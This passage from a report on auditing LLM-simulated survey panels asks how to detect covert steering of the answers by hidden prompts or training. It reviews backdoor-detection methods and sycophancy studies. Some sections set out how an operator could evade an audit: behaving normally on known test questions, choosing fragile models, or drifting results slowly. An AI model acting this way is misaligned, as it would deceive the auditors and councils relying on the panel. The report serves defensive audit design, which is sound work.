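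A system-prompt instruction that affects everyone passes both tests, because the groups and the average move together.

### Answers that hardly move

In backdoor research, unusual stability is a warning sign. A backdoor is a hidden rule, added in training, that makes a model give a chosen output whenever a particular trigger appears. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) looked for backdoors in image classifiers. In one example, a model recognised handwritten digits normally but answered "7" whenever an image had a small square in the corner.

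The detection method blends the incoming image with many others and calculates the entropy of the model's predictions. A normal 8 blended with a 5, a 3 and a 0 gives varied predictions. If the 8 has the square, the model still predicts 7 every time, because the trigger overrides everything else. The method flags inputs with very low entropy. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of clean images, it missed fewer than 1 per cent of those with a trigger.

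In *RAP*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to models that classify text, for example as positive or negative. They adjusted the model's internal representation of a rare word so that adding the word to a clean text lowered the probability of the protected label by a chosen amount, such as 0.1. Adding it to a text that contained a trigger changed the probability much less. The method needs only two predictions per text, while STRIP needs many, but the auditor must be able to alter the model.

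Later work had to adapt the idea to models that write text. According to *ConfGuard* (2025), methods made for classifiers transfer badly because a language model has so many possible outputs. *ConfGuard* uses the model's confidence in each successive token, which is abnormally high and steady while a backdoored model produces its planted text. In most tests, it detected almost all such outputs with few false alarms. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) uses language models as classifiers and checks whether the model's explanation is based on the actual input. It also describes an earlier method, BBCaL, that measures how consistent a prediction remains as the input changes step by step.

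No published work seems to apply this idea to survey answers. An auditor could try it by changing the personas, the wording and the option order, then measuring how much each resident's answers vary on traffic and on the control questions. If a shopkeeper says yes to closing the centre however the prompt describes his dependence on cars, but his answers on other topics change normally with the prompt, something may be overriding the persona.

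This method has two problems. A backdoor detector compares inputs with and without a trigger, but a hidden instruction in the system prompt is always present. The auditor therefore has to use other topics for comparison, and the model may be more certain about traffic than about libraries for reasons unrelated to steering. The method also relies on the instruction having an overwhelming effect, and one that raises support from 52 to 58 per cent leaves most answers free to vary.

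Models can also be abnormally stable without being steered. In *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, Kang (2026) wanted to test whether a model shows a regularity found in human surveys. In a 1997 Gallup poll, 50 per cent of Americans called Bill Clinton honest when asked about him first, and 57 per cent did when asked about Al Gore first. Yet the share who gave different answers about the two men was almost the same in both orders, at 22.1 and 22.5 per cent. The same near-equality appears across 72 datasets.

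Kang couldn't meaningfully run the test on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. Its answers were almost completely fixed for 17 of 18 pairs of questions, and for 7 of 8 when it played a survey respondent. Changing which label belonged to which answer also altered several results. An auditor who treated fixed answers as a sign of steering would have suspected this model on nearly every question.

A panel's stability also depends heavily on the model. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) compared simulated people with real people who had answered the same questions twice, ten days apart. The real people switched from one side of the scale to the other in 8.1 per cent of cases. With a Qwen model, simulated people built by several existing methods switched in 14.9 to 18.1 per cent of cases. With a Gemma model, almost every type of persona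 switched less often than the real people, and one new type switched in only 0.4 per cent of cases. Low sensitivity is therefore worth investigating only if it is confined to one topic or appears without a change of model.

### Combining the evidence

Bayes' rule shows how much a pattern should change an auditor's mind. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that, before looking at the answers, the auditor puts the odds of steering against an innocent update at 1 to 50. The traffic questions then all move towards closing the centre while the controls stay still. The auditor thinks this pattern has a probability of 0.6 under steering and 0.05 under an innocent update:

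new odds = old odds × P(pattern | steering) / P(pattern | innocent update)

= 1/50 × 0.6/0.05 = 0.24

Odds of 0.24 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.24/1.24, or about 19 per cent. The pattern is 12 times as likely under steering, but steering is still the less likely explanation because it was so rare to begin with. The probability depends heavily on the starting odds. It would be 55 per cent if they were 1 to 10, and only 2 per cent if they were 1 to 500.

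Now suppose the shift also survives when the auditor reverses the options. It is tempting to multiply by another 12, but the two patterns are related. If a new model leans towards car-free centres, its answers will probably move the same way in every wording and keep doing so when the options change places. The right probabilities for the reversal result are those that apply once the auditor has already seen the first pattern:

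| Assumption about the reversal result | P under steering | P under innocent update | Combined probability of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first pattern | 0.6 | 0.05 | 74% |
| Partly dependent | 0.8 | 0.5 | 28% |
| Always accompanies the first pattern | 1 | 1 | 19% |

An auditor who wrongly assumed the patterns were independent would report 74 per cent instead of 28 or 19. Adding a third pattern under the same assumption would raise the figure to 97 per cent, even if that pattern provided no new information.

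The safest approach is to treat the whole combination as a single pattern and estimate how often it appears after updates that involve no steering. The auditor could do this by running the panel on successive unsteered versions of several models and counting how often the combination appears. The estimate needs many updates, because even if none of 20 produced the combination, the true rate could still be as high as 14 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. Using that rate instead of 5 per cent lowers the probability of steering in the example from 19 per cent to 8 per cent.

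A specific explanation can also remove the evidence entirely. If the auditor runs the operator's new model version in the reference configuration and finds the same shift, the pattern is as likely under an innocent update as under steering, and the odds return to 1 to 50.

### When to ask the operator for an account

Even near-certainty that an instruction or a training set changed the answers would not show that anyone intended the change. One side of the dispute over intent therefore holds that behaviour alone can never establish steering.

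Graham and colleagues found that models shifted ideologically after training on datasets that a company might use for ordinary work, including 50 answers about workplace policy and 62 about business and finance. Even training on balanced economics answers moved GPT-4.1 slightly to the right. They warn that a company could create such a bias without knowing it, and that someone else could write a similar dataset on purpose. If the two datasets were identical, no test of the resulting models could distinguish the deliberate bias from the accidental one.

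The other side accepts this but points out that an auditor doesn't need proof of intent to ask a question. The operator has the prompt history, rejected wordings and model versions, which the auditor lacks. If a shift has a consistent direction, stays within one topic and matches nothing in the change record, it is reasonable to ask the operator to explain it. At a 19 per cent probability of steering, about four in five such operators would be honest. Asking them for records would take up some of their time, but it would avoid accusing them wrongly.

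A request for an explanation can still be unfair, because a small firm may have kept no logs or a provider may have changed the model without telling anyone. Readers may also take the request as an accusation. Auditors can reduce these problems by requiring the same records from every operator before seeing any results. An operator who can't produce a record has then broken a known rule, but that alone is not evidence of a motive.

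Kröger and Barkett likewise treat a shift that their test detects as a reason to inspect further. However, the material to inspect may be unavailable. For example, xAI never published the altered prompt behind Grok's "white genocide" replies, so Kröger and Barkett couldn't include it in their experiments.

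## How much variation should an audit accept?

An auditor who finds that a panel's answers have shifted must decide whether the shift is large enough to matter. The auditor can't decide this from statistical significance, so someone has to choose a numerical tolerance.

### What professional standards require

Professional bodies have begun to write rules for simulated respondents, mostly about disclosure. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices*, which the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) amended in June 2026, requires people who publish AI-generated responses to label them and describe how they produced them. They should not call the result a "poll" or a "survey". They must also disclose the exact question wording and any instructions to chatbots, which arguably include a panel's system prompt and persona prompts. The code also forbids knowingly choosing methods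 that yield misleading conclusions, which would cover an operator who published the most favourable of twenty wordings. It sets no limit on how far simulated answers may vary.

In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, an AAPOR task force (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) deliberately sets no universal benchmarks or thresholds. It tells researchers to set their own thresholds for acceptable performance before putting a model to use. If small changes to the prompt, data or model lead to different conclusions, it advises caution and adds that the task itself may be flawed.

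*ISO Insight Standard Updated* (Daily Research News Online, 2026) announced a new edition of ISO 20252, the international standard for market, opinion and social research, on 1 September. The new edition adds AI and automation policies and monitoring requirements, according to Research Live's *AI, automation and data quality additions to ISO 20252*. It is unclear from that description whether the standard contains any numerical limit. ESOMAR, an international research industry association, has published lists of questions for buyers of synthetic data and AI services (Research World, *World Standards Day 2025*, 2025). The poll aggregator FiftyPlusOne doesn't need a tolerance because it excludes synthetic polls altogether.

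No polling or market-research body appears to have published a numerical limit on variation for simulated respondents. Government rules are little more help. The US contract terms for AI require contractors to report changes that materially increase bias, but an auditor would still have to decide how many points are material.

Some researchers have proposed numbers of their own. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, give default cut-offs for panels of simulated consumers. One of their checks gives the same personas and prompts to several models and compares how the models rank groups of consumers. If the rank correlation is above 0.80 for every pair of models, the user can go on to the next check. If any pair falls below 0.50, the user should abandon the panel. Another check compares simulated and real answers within each group:

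slope = Cov(real, simulated) / Var(simulated)

A perfectly calibrated panel has a slope of 1, and Tigre and Souto accept slopes from 0.5 to 1.5. They never treat a panel as trustworthy without some human data.

These cut-offs could easily miss steering. If a hidden instruction adds six points to every simulated resident's probability of answering yes, the groups keep their ranking, and the slope stays the same because adding a constant changes neither the covariance nor the variance. Tigre and Souto are also inconsistent about how strictly to apply the cut-offs. When a group's slope falls outside the range, they recommend abandoning the panel in their text, but caution or correction in their summary table.

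### Four bases for a tolerance

An auditor could base the tolerance on replicate noise, the spread across rewordings, wording effects in human surveys, or the margin on which the client's decision turns. In the running example, ten versions of the question about closing the town centre to cars average 52 per cent yes in the reference system and 58 per cent in the audited one. Whether the six-point shift is acceptable depends entirely on the basis:

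| Basis | Tolerance in the example | Six-point shift |
|---|---|---|
| Replicate noise | 0.6 points | Too large |
| Spread across rewordings | 7.5 points | Accepted |
| Human wording effects | Up to 16 points | Accepted |
| Decision margin | 2 points | Too large |

Replicate noise is the easiest to measure, because the auditor only has to rerun the panel. Each system gives 50,000 answers in the example, so chance would move the difference between the two averages by more than 0.6 points less than one time in 20:

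1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 50,000) = 0.006

A larger shift must have another cause, but that cause could be as trivial as a reformatted persona. The tolerance also depends on how many replicates the auditor runs. With one replicate per citizen instead of 25, the tolerance would be 3.1 points, which would give the operator more room to steer.

An audit can avoid flagging trivial changes by basing its tolerance on the spread of results across rewordings. An honest operator could have published any of the ten versions, and their results in the reference system have a standard deviation of 3.7 points. Two standard deviations give a tolerance of 7.5 points. This is reasonable when the auditor has a published figure for only one wording, but too generous when both systems answer the same ten versions, because most of the effect of wording then cancels out in the comparison.

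A tolerance based on fragility also rewards fragile systems. Suppose another panel's results across the ten versions have a standard deviation of only 0.5 points. Its tolerance would be one point, so the auditor would investigate a six-point shift there but accept the same shift in the more fragile panel. An operator who wanted to steer the results could widen the tolerance by choosing a model that is sensitive to wording, or a less stable way of extracting its answers. The tolerance also depends on which versions are tested. Adding an eleventh version that gets 61 per cent in the reference system would raise the tolerance from 7.5 points to 8.9.

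Human wording effects are the wrong standard for this audit. They show how far one public's answers move when the wording changes, whereas the auditor keeps the wording the same and changes the system. The argument for using them is that a simulation shouldn't have to be steadier than the people it simulates. But human wording effects vary so much that an operator could defend almost any shift by choosing the right precedent. Americans' answers about speeches against democracy differed by 16 points depending on whether the question used "allow" or "forbid". Researchers cite that experiment because the effect was so large, and many harmless changes barely affect people.

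The decision margin is the distance between a result and the point at which the client would decide differently. If the council will act on a majority, a reference result of 52 per cent leaves a margin of two points. Using this margin to limit the accepted variation ties the audit to the harm that steering could do, and the limit does not widen when the model is fragile or the audit is small.

A tolerance equal to the result's distance from 50 per cent can still mislead. A reference result of 70 per cent would give a tolerance of 20 points, so an operator could add 19 points without triggering an inquiry. With a result of 50.1 per cent, the tolerance would be too small for any realistic audit to check. The auditor can deal with both problems by setting a maximum tolerance, such as three points, and declaring very close results undecided.

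The decision may also depend on differences between groups rather than on the overall figure. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) had four Claude and Llama models answer questions from two large surveys in the role of real respondents, then checked which demographic group a team would have targeted based on the answers. The models exaggerated the gaps between groups two- to fourfold and pointed to the wrong group in 50 to 72 per cent of cases, although nobody had steered them. If the council wants to know which neighbourhood most opposes the plan, a tolerance for the town-wide figure won't prevent it from picking the wrong one.

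D'Ecclesiis and colleagues therefore match the test to the intended use. They distinguish predictive validity (whether simulated answers match those the same real people gave), distributional validity (whether the average and spread are right) and substantive validity (whether relationships such as differences between groups are right). They don't combine these into one score, because the weights would be arbitrary and could hide trade-offs. In their test of four language models on a European survey about AI, Claude Sonnet 4.6 best predicted individuals' answers, but other models sometimes came closer to the spread of real answers.

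Their framework concerns accuracy and doesn't set a tolerance for steering. But an auditor can follow the same order, first establishing which figure the client will use and then setting a tolerance for it. For the council's majority, the decision margin with a maximum is the best of the four bases.

### Testing whether a shift is small enough

An ordinary significance test is a poor way to clear a panel of steering, because it assumes there is no shift and a small audit will often miss a real one. An operator who is steering the panel would therefore prefer the smallest possible audit.

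Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. It starts by assuming that the shift is at least as large as the tolerance, Δ, and requires evidence that it is smaller:

H₀: shift ≤ −Δ or shift ≥ Δ
H₁: −Δ < shift < Δ

The auditor tests each limit separately at the 5 per cent level. This is equivalent to calculating a 90 per cent confidence interval for the shift and checking that all of it lies between −Δ and Δ. Medicines regulators use the same method for generic drugs. Typically, the 90 per cent interval for how much of the drug reaches the blood must lie between 80 and 125 per cent of the original's figure.

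In the running example, the differences between the two systems on the ten versions have a mean of 6 points and a standard deviation of 0.94. The interval is:

6 ± 1.83 × 0.94/√10 = 6 ± 0.55

The multiplier 1.83 comes from the t distribution for ten observations. The interval runs from 5.5 to 6.5 points, entirely outside a tolerance of two points in either direction, so the shift is too large to accept.

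If the interval crosses one of the limits, the result is inconclusive and the auditor needs to test more versions. With ten versions and this much variation between them, an average shift of up to 1.4 points would pass, a shift of 2.6 or more would fail, and anything in between would be inconclusive.

Without pairing, the interval would be about 5.3 points wide. The tolerance spans only four points, from −2 to 2, so no panel could pass, even with a shift of exactly zero.

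An operator might object that a rise from 52 to 58 per cent changes nothing, because both figures are majorities. The 95 per cent intervals over wordings show why it matters:

| System | Mean yes share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 52% | 49.3% to 54.7% |
| Audited | 58% | 55.8% to 60.2% |

The unsteered reference panel doesn't establish a majority, because its average could have been below 50 per cent if the auditor had written ten different but equally fair versions. The audited panel seems decisive, so the shift has turned an unclear result into one that a council might act on.

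These intervals cover only the uncertainty from wording, so a narrow one doesn't mean that the panel resembles the town. The auditor can narrow them by writing more versions. With 40 versions and the same average and spread, the reference interval would be 50.8 to 53.2 per cent, and the panel would show a slim majority. That majority would mean little unless the 40 versions were a fair selection.

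### How often a conclusion survives

Some researchers ask how many reasonable configurations support a conclusion, rather than how many points a result moves. In specification curve analysis, they run every reasonable combination of choices, sort the results from lowest to highest and examine them together.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) used this method to study anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. It tested 2,430 configurations, combining nine models with different system prompts, questions, anchors and ways of handling outliers. Some configurations showed a stronger effect than is typical in people, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A researcher could have defended any of these conclusions by choosing which configurations to report.

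In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Crainic, Yee and Koh adapt the method to simulated survey respondents. Their Prompt Specification Curve Analysis varies the model, persona, question framing, system prompt style, temperature and number of example answers in the prompt. They applied it to a grid of 2,592 cells across six models, with 600 specifications on three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies.

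On gun control, question framing accounted for 16 per cent of the variance in the answers and the model for 6.5 per cent. On the other two questions, the model accounted for the largest share. An auditor therefore can't assume that the factor that matters most on one question will matter most on another.

The difference between simulated Republicans and Democrats was more stable, with a consistent direction in 95 per cent of specifications on two of the questions and 83 per cent on the third. Crainic and colleagues compare the observed "coverage" with a cut-off near 49 per cent from a permutation test, presumably done by shuffling the respondents' parties.

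Observed coverage exceeded the 49% cut-off by 34 to 46 points, which gives 83% and 95%, the same percentages as for directional consistency. The cut-off therefore seems to be the percentage of specifications that would point in the expected direction if party made no difference.

Passing this cut-off is evidence that an effect is real within the simulation. It doesn't limit how much the size of the effect may vary, since gaps of 5 points in one specification and 50 in another would count as agreement. It also doesn't show that the effect is accurate. On the questions that Crainic and colleagues considered well posed, the models' partisan gaps were about 1.7 to 2.2 times as large as those in the real survey.

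High consistency can mislead an auditor. In the running example, the reference system gives a majority for closing the centre in six of the ten versions, while the audited system does so in all ten. An auditor who trusted conclusions because they held across many wordings would prefer the audited panel, which had moved six points. The auditor should compare the two systems' curves and not judge the audited curve by itself.

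### A minimum standard for reliability

An auditor can refuse to certify a fragile panel instead of giving it a larger tolerance. Huang and Cai (2026) use a minimum standard of this kind, which they call a reliability gate, in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*. Their study is about sycophancy, a model's tendency to give way to a user's opinion, not about simulated citizens.

They gave models 240 short moral accounts, wrote in a first verdict of "wrong" or "acceptable" for the model, and then had the user express an opinion or challenge the verdict. For each account, they measured how far this pressure moved the model's next verdict. They did this with the two possible verdicts listed in each order, and calculated the correlation r between the two sets of effects. The Spearman–Brown formula converts r into an estimate of how reliable the average of the two orders is:

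reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

A model passes if its median reliability across the kinds of pressure is at least 0.5. The pressure must also have an effect equivalent to changing the probability of a verdict by at least 20 points when the user switches sides.

A reliability of 0.5 is a lenient standard, because it requires a correlation of only 0.33 between the two orders. In 7 of 36 cases, the choice of scale also determined whether a model passed. For one version of the small open model OLMo-3 7B, reliability was 0.81 on the logit scale and −0.13 on the probability scale.

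Testing one kind of perturbation isn't enough either. Another small model, Apertus v1 8B, had a reliability of 0.98 when Huang and Cai compared two wordings of the user's opinion, but only 0.09 when they compared the two answer orders. An auditor who tested only rewordings would have judged it almost perfectly reliable.

An auditor could adapt the gate by measuring the shift between the reference and audited systems on 50 questions, once with "yes" first and once with "no" first. If the largest shifts don't fall on the same questions in both orders, there is little point in looking for a pattern across topics. The auditor would then report that the panel is too sensitive to order to audit, which removes the advantage of choosing a fragile model.

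The gate also needs a limit in percentage points. A model that always adds 20 points to whichever option comes last could pass with a perfect correlation, because the shift is the same on every question. The auditor could require that reversing the options moves the average yes share by no more than the tolerance. The 0.5 figure is not an established standard for panels, so an auditor who uses it should explain why it is strict enough.

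### Checking 50 questions at a time

A council might monitor a panel on many subjects. If an auditor tests 50 questions at the 5 per cent level and nothing has changed, each round will produce an average of 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 false alarms. An operator would soon learn to dismiss alarms, including real ones.

As with weekly tests of one panel, the remedy is to divide the significance level by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction). An audit of 50 questions would then test each one at a significance level of 0.05/50 = 0.001. The correction works even if the questions are related.

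The stricter level raises the number of versions that the sign-flip test needs:

| Paired versions | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2/1,024 = 0.00195 |
| 11 | 2/2,048 = 0.00098 |
| 12 | 2/4,096 = 0.00049 |

Ten versions cannot reach 0.001, however large the shift. The auditor needs at least eleven, all moving in the same direction. With twelve, one version can move slightly the other way. If the correction also has to cover four rounds a year, the significance level falls to 0.05/200 = 0.00025, and the minimum rises to thirteen versions.

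A t-based interval can reach the corrected level with ten versions. For the running example, the 99.9 per cent interval is 4.6 to 7.4 points, still well above the tolerance of two. But the interval assumes the differences are roughly normally distributed, and ten are too few to check that.

Stricter tests also miss more real shifts. If an operator steers eight traffic questions slightly, each shift may be too small to reach the 0.001 threshold alone. An auditor who suspects steering on a particular topic can average the eight questions and test them as one, as long as the audit plan already groups them.

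When certifying a panel, unlike when raising an alarm, the auditor can keep each test at the 5 per cent level, provided that all 50 questions must pass the equivalence test. The chance of wrongly certifying a panel with at least one excessive shift is then no more than 5 per cent, because the question with that shift would have to pass its own test. However, honest panels will often fail. If each question has a 95 per cent chance of passing and the questions are independent, all 50 will pass only 8 per cent of the time. The auditor should therefore plan to retest inconclusive questions with additional versions.

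Monitoring also requires a fixed reference. If the auditor compares each round only with the previous one, an operator can add 1.4 points every quarter, pass every time and move the result by 5.6 points in a year. Comparing every round with the original reference would expose this, although real opinion may also change over a year. Rothschild and colleagues recommend rerunning a fixed set of test data to detect changes in the model, and using outside evidence to distinguish model changes from changes in the population.

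### What to fix beforehand

An auditor who already knows that the panel has moved six points can reach either verdict by choosing the tolerance. The panel would fail with a tolerance of two points and pass with one of 7.5, and both choices have a respectable justification. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* found the same kind of flexibility among researchers who build the panels. In both cases, the remedy is to register a dated plan where neither side can alter it.

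Disclosure after publication is useful but can't replace registration. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) found that researchers report their models and generation settings inconsistently and often overlook how they extract answers. It also points out that comparing several prompts only identifies the best of an arbitrary selection. Crainic and colleagues propose a Prompt Specification Reporting Standard to make such choices visible, but a report written afterwards can still leave out configurations that gave inconvenient results.

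The plan should include the rewordings, but the operator shouldn't see all of them. An operator who knew every version could prepare the system to behave normally on those and steer the answers to others. The council and the operator can still review one set for loaded wording, while an independent reviewer checks a second set that the operator hasn't seen. If the panel's answers shift by one point on the known versions and by six on the withheld ones, a single average would hide that difference from the auditor.

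The operator can record every question that reaches its system, so withheld versions work only once and each round needs new ones. With 50 questions and eleven versions of each, the auditor needs 550 versions. Putting each version to 200 citizens with 25 replicates would give 2.75 million answers per system. Using five replicates instead would cut this to 550,000 and usually reduce precision only slightly.

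The plan should also name the exact model version and the system prompt, personas, settings and combining rule of the reference configuration. It should say what the auditor will do when the provider updates or withdraws the model. Before the old version becomes unavailable, the auditor should collect its answers to every question to measure the effect of the update later.

The auditor can register the tolerance as a number or as a formula. For the council's question, the formula could be the distance between the reference average and 50 per cent, up to a maximum of three points. The auditor then runs the reference system, records the resulting tolerance of two points, and only then questions the audited system. The plan should also state the scale, the reliability standard, the correction for multiple tests and the largest number of versions the auditor may add after an inconclusive result.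 Without that limit, an auditor could keep adding versions until the interval gave the desired result.

Finally, the parties should agree in advance on what follows a breach. For example, the auditor might repeat the test with new withheld versions, and the operator might have two weeks to supply its prompt history and records of discarded runs. Until the operator explains the shift, the council could publish the reference and audited figures together or publish neither. If the parties wait until a breach occurs, the operator will have a reason to argue for a larger tolerance, and a council that likes the result will have little reason to object.
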